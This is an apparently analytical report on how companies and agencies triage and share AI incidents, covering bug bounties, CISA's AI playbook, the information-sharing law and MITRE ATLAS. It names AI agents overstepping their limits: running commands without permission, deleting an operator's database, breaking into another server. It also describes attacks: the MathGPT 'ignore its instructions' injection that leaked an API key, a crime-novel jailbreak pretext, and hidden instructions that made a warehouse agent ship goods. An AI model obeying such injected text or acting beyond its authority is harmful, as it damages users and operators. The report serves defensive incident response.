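Google's AI bug bounty pays its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data. Hidden instructions are an obvious way to carry out such an attack, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. The exclusion presumably covers injections that only change what the model writes. Text on a web page that makes an assistant insult its user would then be a content issue, while text that makes it delete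 the user's files would be a security flaw.

OpenAI handles hijacked agents through a safety bounty that it opened in March 2026 alongside its security bounty. OpenAI (2026) requires the hijack to work at least half the time. That makes reports easier to check, but it would exclude an attack that works one time in ten. An attacker who sent ten emails carrying that attack would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

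OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from both its technical vulnerability policy and its public safety bounty, although it occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Anthropic excludes them from its security bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. The bounty's May 2026 rules give a different address from Anthropic's December 2025 disclosure policy, which could confuse reporters.

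Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of questions.

Google wants reports of harmful output to come through the feedback function inside each product. This function records the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). That is a good reason to keep such reports out of a queue built for software bugs. Microsoft, however, takes many of them through its security response center, including reports of content that encourages self-harm or treats groups unfairly. It decides only whether each report is in scope for investigation and does not rate its severity.

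**Unwanted agent actions.** OpenAI has the broadest rule of the four. It invites reports of any potentially harmful action by its agents if the reporter shows that the harm is plausible and material, and it doesn't seem to require an attacker. Anthropic accepts reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, ran commands without the required permission, but it is likely to close many of them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. If a user lets Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files, Anthropic considers the user responsible for the result.

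| Company | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Harmful output | Unwanted agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Product feedback | Security flaw if it affects a victim's account or data | Product feedback | Security flaw if an attacker causes it |
| Microsoft | No separate entry; probably content | Security flaw, rated by impact | Case by case, unrated | Security flaw if injected instructions cause it |
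| OpenAI | Refused, apart from private campaigns | Safety bounty if it reliably hijacks an agent | Separate safety channels | Safety bounty if the harm is material |
| Anthropic | Email, with bounties for some types | Not named in the security bounty's rules | Email | Permission bypasses accepted; auto-accepted edits refused |

These rules also affect what outsiders look for. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI reserves the new maximum for exceptional critical findings. A researcher who hopes to be paid has little reason to spend a week documenting a chatbot's bad medical advice.

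### Who does what in the response guides

A company that receives a report still has to decide who handles it. CoSAI's framework puts nearly everything under a security response. Its list of AI security incidents includes jailbreaks, offensive replies to harmless prompts, and "rogue agentic AI", such as an agent that closes a curtain because the user said thanks.

CoSAI provides a sample responsibility chart and tells organizations to adapt it. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person has the final say.

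| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
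| Write the post-mortem | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

Neither the chart nor a second one covering the upkeep of automated response procedures includes a safety team. The AI engineer both carries out the technical investigation and has the final say over it, so an engineer who built the model could be judging their own work.

The chart also assigns someone to take the model offline but nobody to bring it back online. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI recommends testing a restored model for robustness and bias, and checking it against performance and fairness thresholds, before a full relaunch. An organization could fill the gap by adding a row for returning the model to service and making a safety lead accountable for it.

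That lead may need help from the model's provider. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for safety alignment and built-in guardrails, and the business using the model responsible for its own prompts, filters and incident detection. The shop with the generous agent can rewrite the system prompt itself, but would probably need the provider to retrain the model.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a *GenAI Incident Response Guide* in 2025 that is also written for security practitioners. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is written for a wider audience of chief AI officers, chief information security officers and CSIRTs. It organizes the response around observability (how well people can understand what the AI is doing and why) and controllability (whether they can stop or change it), rather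 than around two teams.

A team that can stop a system but doesn't understand it will tend to shut down too much. If the team understands the system but can't stop it, the damage may continue. In many companies, the security team will be better placed to cut off access and the safety team to interpret the behavior. If so, the institute's scheme is a reason to call both teams at the start, although someone still has to be in charge.

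*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended changing CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks for federal agencies to cover AI systems and to require chief information security officers to consult chief AI officers, privacy officials, and others. The security officers would only have to consult these officials, so they would still lead the response. That makes more sense for an intrusion than for an AI tool that makes biased decisions about benefits.

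It is unclear whether CISA has made the change. The October 2026 practices on control incidents are separate from those playbooks. Without waiting for CISA, an agency can write the consultation into its own response plan, with the chief AI officer's phone number and a rule for who decides if the two officials disagree.

### A dangerous answer with no break-in

Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot that she is writing a crime novel and, after several attempts, gets accurate instructions for making a toxic gas at home. She reports the incident. She hasn't seen anyone else's data, and every system is working normally.

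Under Microsoft's classification, the handler would first look for a security impact and find none, so they would treat the report as a content issue. Microsoft's category for chemical and similar threats covers information that is not readily available to the public. The handler would also weigh how detailed the answer was and how the user interacted with the model. If the chatbot repeated something from the first page of a web search, the report would probably be out of scope. If the chatbot corrected the researcher's mistakes and suggested substitutes for ingredients she couldn't buy, the case for investigating would be much stronger. Even then, the report would have no severity rating, so it would be hard to rank against a prompt injection rated critical.

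Under CoSAI's framework, someone takes charge of the same report almost immediately, because jailbreaks are on the list of incidents. The incident commander declares the incident and an AI engineer investigates. They might add an emergency filter, strengthen the guardrails and then try to reproduce the attack. However, nobody on the sample chart has the job of judging whether the instructions would work or how much they would help a poisoner. Repeating the original prompt could also make a weak fix look adequate, because a filter that catches requests about crime novels would pass that test but miss a similar request from someone claiming to be a chemistry teacher.

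The safety team should lead on this incident because the fix is a change in the model's behavior, and someone has to test whether it works across many different pretexts. The security team can help by searching the logs for other accounts that used the same technique.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, that covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. After a dispute over a jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model, the company said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic adds up scores for how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

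If a technique gives the attacker nothing new, it scores zero and isn't scored further. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. A similar scale for chemical advice would let responders rank the researcher's report against security tickets, though judging what a poisoner could already find out is probably harder than checking what a scanner detects.

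### Signs of a bad assignment

The clearest sign that neither team has taken a report is a ticket closed as "not a vulnerability" with no other owner. The security team may be right about the label, but a named person or team still needs to accept the report, and sending the reporter a link to a feedback form doesn't show that anyone has. OpenAI's arrangement for its two bounties is better because its staff may move a report between the safety and security programs according to "scope and ownership".

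Another sign is that the team has used the wrong test to close the ticket. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to a patient, one safe answer to the same question is not enough. The opposite mistake is to reduce how often data leaks instead of closing the access path. If an assistant leaks client files in 1% of attempts instead of 10%, an attacker can still get them by trying repeatedly.

Some bad assignments only become visible after a few weeks. An unrated safety report may rank below every rated security ticket, even trivial ones. A team may also close a report as a duplicate of a larger repair project that turns out not to cover it. Somebody should check those reports again when the project ends.

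An incident can also involve several companies without any of them taking charge of it. In one of the Japan AI Safety Institute's scenarios, hidden instructions in an outside report cause an AI agent to ship goods from a warehouse at night. One company blames unexpected commands, another reports that its system was operating normally, and the warehouse goes back to manual work without anyone finding the cause.

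## Reporting an AI incident to CISA under its 2025 playbook

Any of the companies in that warehouse dispute could have asked an outside body to compare their accounts. In the United States, that might well be CISA, since hidden instructions are a form of attack. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA's JCDC published on January 14, 2025, explains how companies can report an attack on an AI system and what CISA may do with the report. The playbook is voluntary. It suits attacks well, but a company whose AI system hurt someone without any attacker will have to leave much of the playbook's checklist blank. CISA also excludes the harm itself from the playbook's scope.

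### Two exercises

Before writing the playbook, CISA held a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their decisions in an imaginary emergency. On June 13, 2024, more than 50 experts met at a Microsoft facility in Reston, Virginia, to work through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. According to CyberScoop, 15 companies took part, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

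Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second exercise later that year. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the playbook there, according to CISA's web page for the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in the two exercises. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the agency's launch statement that their expertise had shaped the playbook.

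Security specialists dominated at least the first exercise. CISA named 13 of the companies that attended, and four of them (Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence) specialized in protecting AI systems. The other government participants came from the FBI, the NSA, the Defense and Justice departments, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CISA's list includes no health or consumer safety agency. These participants suited an exercise about an attack, but their backgrounds may help explain why the playbook describes attackers much more precisely than it describes the people an AI system might hurt.

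### Sending the report

The reporter first chooses between two channels, one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities. The reporter uses the incident channel if hidden text has already made the warehouse agent ship goods, and the vulnerability channel if a researcher finds that the agent obeys hidden text before anyone has exploited the flaw.

Anyone, whether or not they are a JCDC member, can email a report to the JCDC or use CISA's web forms, which send the information over an encrypted channel. Members who use a form should also email their JCDC contact. CISA wants people to submit working demonstrations of an attack that are not yet public through the vulnerability form, because an email could reach the wrong person.

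A company can file the incident form without an account, and CISA estimates that the form takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. Companies that sign in can save a draft, track the report and follow up with CISA. Malicious files go through a separate form, with the incident number attached so that analysts can match them to the report.

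In Checklist 1, which covers handling, the reporter picks a Traffic Light Protocol label and adds any other limits on what CISA may do with the information. The warehouse operator might mark the hidden instructions TLP:GREEN so that other warehouses can search their own documents for them. If the operator marked everything TLP:RED, CISA could not warn anyone else without asking the operator first.

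Checklist 2 in CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) is a tear sheet with nine headings for describing the event. Under the first, the reporter states whether the report concerns an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or suspicious activity. The reporter also gives a level of confidence and says whether the information came firsthand. Later headings cover the AI system, the victims, the attacker and the technical evidence.

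CISA welcomes reports with items left blank. It asks its partners to share information "early and often" because the root causes of AI security problems are hard to identify. That advice suits the warehouse operator, who can report a strange shipment today and send the hidden text next week.

### What CISA does with it

CISA first combines the report with related information and validates it, removing benign indicators, which are traces that looked suspicious but turn out to be harmless. For example, an unfamiliar internet address in the warehouse's logs might belong to the company's own backup service. If CISA passed that address on as a sign of attack, other companies could block their own backups.

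Analysts then study what is left and enrich it with context from other sources. They might find that the server hosting the poisoned document had also sent phishing emails to two shipping firms. CISA also anonymizes the data before deciding what to share within the limits of the TLP label.

In the last stage, CISA takes defensive action. It might notify other likely victims, distribute a way to detect the attack, publish an advisory, or work with partners against the attacker's servers. It can take several of these steps at once and revise them as the facts change.

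The process is well designed for an attack that might recur elsewhere, because it uses one company's report to warn others. But it does not commit CISA to finding out why the reporting company's agent obeyed the hidden text, so the company should not wait for CISA to do so.

### MathGPT and a wrong dose

The playbook includes a completed example based on a real prompt injection against MathGPT in January 2023. MathGPT was a public website that used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to answer math questions. Because GPT-3 was unreliable at arithmetic, the site had it write a short program for each question, then ran the program and displayed the result.

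A user realized that MathGPT would run other code too if he could get the model to write it. He told the model to ignore its instructions and extracted the site's API key, the secret code that let it use GPT-3. A thief with the key could have used up the owner's budget. With another prompt, the user made the program run forever, which left the site hanging. The people running the site and its hosting platform then filtered certain prompts and replaced the key.

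In an invented case, for comparison, a nurse asks a hospital's chatbot how often to give a patient methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, and it answers "daily". Doctors usually prescribe the drug once a week for this condition, and patients have died after mistakenly taking it every day. The patient becomes seriously ill after several doses, and a pharmacist spots the mistake. The hospital repeats the question 200 times and gets the same wrong answer nine times. It finds no hidden instructions, stolen accounts or tampering.

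The table condenses both cases under the nine headings of Checklist 2.

| Heading | MathGPT | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Confirmed prompt injection that ran outside code | Harmful answer; no known attack or vulnerability |
| First detection | Prompts that produced unexpected code and output | Pharmacist's check; no indicators of compromise |
| System and network vulnerabilities | The site ran code from the model without adequate limits | None found |
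| Affected AI systems | MathGPT, using GPT-3 | Chatbot, model version, developer and settings |
| Affected users or victims | The site's owner and possibly its users | One patient, with severe harm |
| Broader impacts of the attack | Exposed key, site outage, possible costs | No attack; the hospital suspends the chatbot |
| Mitigations | Prompt filters and a new key | Chatbot offline; the hospital may restore an older version |
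| Attribution and malicious actor profile | A user testing the site with prompt injection | Empty |
| Technical data and analysis | The hostile prompts and what they produced | An ordinary question and the wrong answer |

The hospital can fill in everything about the AI system, which is the information another hospital with the same chatbot would most need. It can also estimate how many people the failure affected and rate the harm on the checklist's four-level scale, from negligible to severe. The checklist's two examples of harm are financial and reputational, but the hospital can also enter physical harm.

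Then the form becomes much less useful. Its longest section, on the malicious actor, has 11 items, such as the attacker's identity, tools and attempts to cover their tracks, and nearly all of them stay empty. The fields for the initial access vector (how the intruder got in), lateral movement (how the intruder spread to other machines) and stolen data also stay empty.

The checklist also has no obvious place for some of the hospital's best evidence. It has no item for how often the failure recurs, although knowing that nine answers in 200 were wrong would help another hospital more than any single transcript. It also has no item for the correct answer, so an analyst who didn't know the drug could read the whole exchange without noticing the error.

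Validation could remove still more of the report. This is an inference from CISA's description of its process, since the playbook has no worked example of a failure without an attacker. The hospital's technical traces would probably be its own network address, the address of the chatbot vendor's service and a fingerprint of the model file. All are benign, and an analyst would be right to remove them, because other hospitals that blocked the vendor's address would cut off their own chatbots. That would leave only a written account of a bad answer, with nothing for a security tool to search for. CISA might then close the report, file it or pass it to someone who knows about medicines, but the playbook does not commit CISA to passing it on.

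A hospital should report the incident even while it is still looking for an attacker. It can mark the event as suspicious and unconfirmed, attach the exchange and explain in plain words why the answer was dangerous. If someone has tampered with the vendor's model, reports from other hospitals might reveal it sooner than the first hospital's logs would.

### The limit on safety topics

CISA would have a published reason to close the hospital's report. According to the fact sheet, "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment" are outside the playbook's intended scope, and CISA tells companies to deal with them promptly under their own procedures. Questions of fairness and ethics are also outside the intended scope.

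Read literally, the disclaimer would also exclude many attacks. If an intruder altered the chatbot to recommend daily methotrexate, that would be a risk to human life too. CISA would presumably still want to hear about the intruder, while the hospital looked after the patient. It seems more sensible to read the disclaimer as limiting which part of an event CISA handles, since the agency protects hospitals and power plants from attack.

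CISA doesn't explain the limit in the fact sheet, but several reasons are plausible. Its analysts can trace a hostile server, but they are not the right people to judge a dose of methotrexate or decide whether a hiring tool discriminates. Chatbots give many bad answers, and sorting through reports of them would delay staff in reaching the intrusions. A nurse with a patient in danger also needs a doctor's help, which a CISA form can't provide. Finally, as the next part shows, the law that protects companies when they share information about attacks may not protect them when they share descriptions of bad answers, so asking for those descriptions could expose companies to risks they had not expected.

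The reporter often can't tell which kind of event it is. CISA acknowledges that root causes are hard to identify and asks for early reports for that reason. It also said that the two exercises aimed to gather information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". This is limited support for a broader playbook, because the listed objectives still refer mostly to cyber incidents and the phrase may refer only to unusual attacks on AI.

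I think the limit is still reasonable despite the objection, since CISA can fairly decline to investigate a medical error. It is harder to defend a process in which CISA may examine a report, find no attacker and stop without telling the hospital who else should see it. CISA could fix much of this, without becoming responsible for medicine, by providing a short list of other authorities and promising to tell whoever filed the report when it has ruled out an attack.

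### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet about incidents. A customer might use a company's report in a lawsuit, a journalist might request it from the government, and a regulator might treat it as an admission of wrongdoing. Competitors who exchange information also risk violating antitrust law.

The 2015 sharing law reduces those risks. Its text on govinfo lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Shared material is exempt from public records requests, keeps its legal privilege and remains proprietary. The law also limits regulators' use of the material for enforcement and protects companies that share it properly from liability. It creates no duty to share anything or act on what others share.

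Those protections depend on two definitions. A cyber threat indicator is information that describes or identifies certain features of an attack or weakness. The list in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2017) includes security vulnerabilities, ways of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, malicious remote control of a system, and the harm an incident has caused or could cause. It also covers any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

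PolicyRisk's *Title 6—Domestic Security* summarizes the current definition of a cybersecurity threat as an action taken on or through a computer system that could, without authorization, harm the system's security, confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service and speech that the First Amendment protects.

The MathGPT incident is a clear case. The hostile prompts were a way to run unauthorized code and obtain a secret key, so a company that shared them could reasonably expect protection.

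The methotrexate answer probably doesn't fit. The hospital authorized the chatbot to answer the nurse, and the wrong answer did not damage or expose any system. The hospital could cite the list's mention of harm from an incident, but the example there is information stolen through a cybersecurity threat. The law also requires the sharing to have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting systems and their information, while a warning about methotrexate is meant to protect patients.

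Legal protection is less clear for jailbreaks. Checklist 2 asks for the "adversarial prompt" and the response that shows the attack worked. Suppose the prompt came from the crime novelist who talked a chatbot into explaining how to make a toxic gas. If she broke only the chatbot's terms of use, her prompt may not describe a cybersecurity threat, and the law may not protect it when the company sends it to CISA, even though the checklist requests it. The company could argue that the prompt reveals a vulnerability because the same technique might defeat a control that guards data. That argument would be stronger if the company had tested the technique.

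An AI agent that breaks into a server without being told to fits the definition better than either of these. The definition is based on an action and its unauthorized effects, and does not clearly require a human attacker. A company could probably share the addresses and techniques the agent used, but it is less certain that the law would protect an account of why the model behaved that way.

CISA also says in the fact sheet that the law covers information about AI only if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. Sharing information that doesn't qualify isn't illegal for that reason alone. The hospital can still warn CISA or another hospital, but it would have to consider patient privacy, its contract with the vendor and a possible lawsuit without the law's protection. It could sensibly send any indicators in one report and have its lawyers review a separate account of the chatbot's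 behavior. The TLP label sets expectations about how recipients share the information, but it doesn't provide legal protection.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program may offer another route. Information that companies submit through CISA's incident form can qualify for protection from disclosure under the program, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Hospitals count as critical infrastructure, but the program is meant to protect information about the security of such facilities, so a report about a wrong dose probably wouldn't fit well there either.

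### Lapses and short extensions

The law's protections expired on September 30, 2025, even for ordinary threat indicators. Congress revived them on November 12 in the bill that reopened the federal government, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*.

The protections lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed another extension on February 3 that lasted until September 30. A stopgap then moved the deadline to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. As of December 5, 2026, the protections are in force but will expire in six days unless Congress extends them again.

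During the first lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* warned that the legal risk had grown, particularly for companies sharing with other companies. The lapse seems to have had less effect on sharing itself. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence about attacks, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share.

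Daniel has a good view of what established members do, but less of a view of companies that never joined. Those companies matter more for AI incidents because many AI developers and their customers are new to this kind of sharing. A bank with a decade of agreements and practice can probably get through a short lapse, while a two-year-old company that makes medical chatbots may wait for it to end.

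Most of the dispute over renewing the law has little to do with AI. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal unless it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaints about content moderation concern the agency, which shares the initials CISA with the law. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of conflating the two.

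Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the law through fiscal 2035, one of them without changes. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups want Congress to attach an extension of that length to the annual defense bill. According to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, about three dozen business groups argued for renewal partly on the grounds that AI had made the threats more urgent.

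A ten-year extension would end the lapses, but if Congress left the definitions unchanged, it could also remove the pressure to revise them. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give lawmakers time to revise them. He thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would like them to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That would help AI companies protect their products, but it wouldn't help the hospital. Because there was no attack, the hospital would need Congress to protect a different kind of information.

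### The playbook and the form in late 2026

In January 2025, Easterly promised regular updates to the playbook, and the fact sheet calls for periodic ones, but CISA does not appear to have issued a revised edition by early December 2026. NIST staff were still quoting the original definition of an AI cybersecurity incident at their workshop in May, which suggests that CISA had not replaced it.

The playbook also seems to have had no public evaluation. Useful figures would include how many AI reports CISA received, how many it turned into warnings, how long that took, and how many it closed because they involved no attacker. The 150 participants are good evidence that CISA consulted widely, but not that sending a report is worth half an hour of an incident lead's time. CISA may also have less capacity for this work than it did in 2025. Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from the agency and blames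 reduced staff and funding, and the White House left CISA out of its AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

CISA updated its general incident form on November 9, 2026. The new version removes duplicate questions and has reporters state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider threat. It also describes attackers' behavior using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of techniques used against ordinary computer systems. These changes should help analysts notice when attacks on different organizations belong to the same campaign.

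Neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec mentions a question about AI among the changes to the general form. In Checklist 2, however, CISA asks for the model's name and version, its developer and any agent platform in use, and invites reporters to cite techniques from ATLAS as well as ATT&CK. A company that completes only the general form could therefore omit details that would let CISA connect two failures of the same model. Mascellino notes that CISA did not say whether it would use the general form for the mandatory reporting rule, which is still awaiting White House approval.

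The four categories are also awkward for an AI agent that acts without instructions. If a coding agent deletes its operator's database, "insider threat" is probably the closest choice, because the agent was using access that somebody had given it, but an analyst who saw that label would expect a disgruntled employee. If the agent breaks into another company, the victim would more naturally choose "hacking techniques", so two reports about the same agent could end up in different categories. Both companies should name the agent and its model version in their reports, or email CISA the completed Checklist 2, so that an analyst has some chance of matching the two incidents.

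## Recording and sharing incidents through MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. People reporting an incident with CISA's Checklist 2 can cite ATLAS techniques, which gives analysts a common vocabulary for attacks on different companies. Since October 2024, MITRE has also run AI Incident Sharing, which lets organizations report incidents confidentially and receive anonymized data about incidents elsewhere. MITRE says the initiative covers "attacks or accidents", but accidents fit poorly because MITRE built both the vocabulary and the incident records around an attacker.

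### Tactics, techniques and case studies

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog for ordinary computer systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or getting data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* describes tactics as the "why" of an attack and techniques as the "how".

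Mitigations are measures that can stop a technique from working, such as guardrails that limit a model's output. Case studies break a real attack or an exercise into steps and label each step with a tactic and a technique.

The *Case Studies Page* of ATLAS's predecessor describes an exercise in which Microsoft's red team (specialists who attack a system to test it) used a valid account to find the model file behind an internal Azure service. The team searched offline for inputs that would fool the model, then used them against the live service. Using a valid account is an ordinary hacking technique from ATT&CK, while crafting misleading inputs is specific to AI. Attacks often combine ordinary and AI-specific techniques, so it helps that MITRE updates ATLAS with each new version of ATT&CK and lets analysts view both in one tool.

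ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK, though it has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of September 2025. The newest totals, from the security training organization EC-Council, are 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations as of about August 2026. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, so the comparable figure for September 2025 would be 112. The part of ATT&CK that covers business networks had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

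Much of the growth concerns AI agents. In autumn 2025, the agent security company Zenity contributed 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including ways to plant false memories in an agent and to make it leak data through its own tools. The first update of 2026 added the case of SesameOp, malware that received commands through OpenAI's API, which made its traffic look like ordinary use of an AI service.

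*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the phase of work that ended in April. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has started publishing rapid reports on major incidents. Users can filter techniques by maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic exercise, and attackers have used a "realized" one in a real incident. It makes sense for an incident lead with a small budget to start with the realized techniques.

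The agent techniques still describe an agent that someone has turned against its owner. CIRCL, a response center in Luxembourg, has imported ATLAS techniques into a platform for sharing threat information, where a typical description begins "Adversaries may".

### The incident sharing initiative

MITRE launched the initiative on October 2, 2024, as part of Secure AI, a project to expand ATLAS (MITRE, 2024). More than 15 organizations worked with MITRE on it, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC.

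Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and the MITRE center behind the project, explain that a data-sharing agreement covers each submission, which MITRE stores in a protected database. MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the data with a community of trusted contributors. Submitting an incident also gets the reporter's organization considered for membership in that community.

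Christina Liaghati told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024) that MITRE kept the number of required fields low to make reporting easier. That should bring in more reports, but reports with few details are harder to compare.

MITRE based the records on STIX 2.1, a standard machine-readable format for threat information. A STIX bundle is a file of linked objects. One object might describe a piece of malware, another the internet address it contacts, and a third the relationship between them. Security software can read the bundle and search a company's network for that address without anyone retyping it. MITRE lists four kinds of information that can be vital to share: the affected AI artifacts (such as models and datasets), the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident.

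Anonymity gives companies a good reason to report, but it can remove useful information. A stolen password works much the same way at any bank, so responders lose little by not knowing which bank was affected. But to be useful, a warning about a chatbot's dangerous advice needs details such as the model version and the setting, which could identify the company in a small industry.

MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received or shared. In their progress report, Cunningham and Dotter count techniques, mitigations and case studies, but not submissions. The 57 case studies can't replace that number, because some come from press reports or exercises and a confidential report may never become a public case study. Without a count, a company can't tell whether membership would bring it regular warnings or almost none. Muncaster reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE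 Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) that an industry group plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange, which may soon give companies another option.

### Coding the PyTorch compromise

PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, was the target of a dependency confusion attack in December 2022. Its prerelease "nightly" version needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The standard installer, pip, gave PyPI priority, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the malicious package.

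PromptRiskDB's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain*, a copy of the ATLAS record, divides the attack into three steps. The table adds the traces another team could look for.

| Tactic | Technique | What happened | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | AI supply chain compromise | pip installed the fake torchtriton | The malicious file, by its location or hash |
| Collection | Data from local system | The program read system details, login keys and files in the user's home folder | Unexpected access to those keys and files |
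| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via cyber means | The program sent the data out inside encrypted DNS queries | Queries to the attacker's domain |

DNS is the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. Most networks let those lookups through, which makes them a convenient place to hide stolen data.

The coding leaves out the execution step, which matters to responders because a machine could have the malicious package installed without having lost any data. PyTorch explains that the malicious program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. A team coding the attack today could add this step, since Liaghati and Baker list a technique for running a malicious package among the 2024 additions to ATLAS.

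PyTorch's developers learned of the package on the afternoon of December 30. They published its hash and a command that checked whether a machine had the file. They also renamed their own package and registered a dummy under the new name on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. Another company could use all of this without knowing who the attacker was, and the ATLAS record lists the actor as "Unknown".

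Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Responders did not have to decide whether to believe this, because the files had left people's machines and the traces were the same either way. ATLAS suits this case because it describes the attacker's actions in detail and requires very little information about motive.

### Clearview AI's open door

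In 2020, Mossab Hussein of the security company SpiderSilk found a server holding the source code of Clearview AI, which makes a facial recognition tool. The server required a password but was misconfigured to let anyone register an account. Hussein found credentials there that gave access to Clearview's cloud storage, which held copies of its apps and about 70,000 video samples.

The early version of the ClearviewAI case on the *Case Studies Page* states that "No Adversarial ML techniques were used". It recommends ordinary security measures, namely limiting permissions, requiring a second login factor and monitoring access. The later record, which PromptRiskDB's *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration* reproduces, classifies the event as an incident and lists "Researchers at spiderSilk" as the actor.

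The record has four steps. The first two, under Resource Development, the tactic for acquiring things an attack will need, cover how the researcher got an account. The third, under Collection, covers what the credentials gave access to. The fourth, under Impact, is that future releases of Clearview's app "could have been compromised", although nobody compromised them. Someone who counts impacts in ATLAS without reading the text of each step could therefore include one that never happened.

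It still makes sense to include this case in ATLAS because a thief could have taken the same steps, and a company can check its own servers for the same mistake. ATLAS can include an event with no malicious attacker as long as somebody took a series of steps that an attacker might take.

The steps leave out much of what happened at Clearview, including who set up the server and why nobody noticed the misconfiguration. The record also treats the videos as files the researcher reached, and has no obvious place for any people who appear in them. IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI's internal data* reports that Clearview's founder said the exposure included no personally identifiable information or biometric identifiers. Anyone writing a record organized around people in the videos would have to examine that claim.

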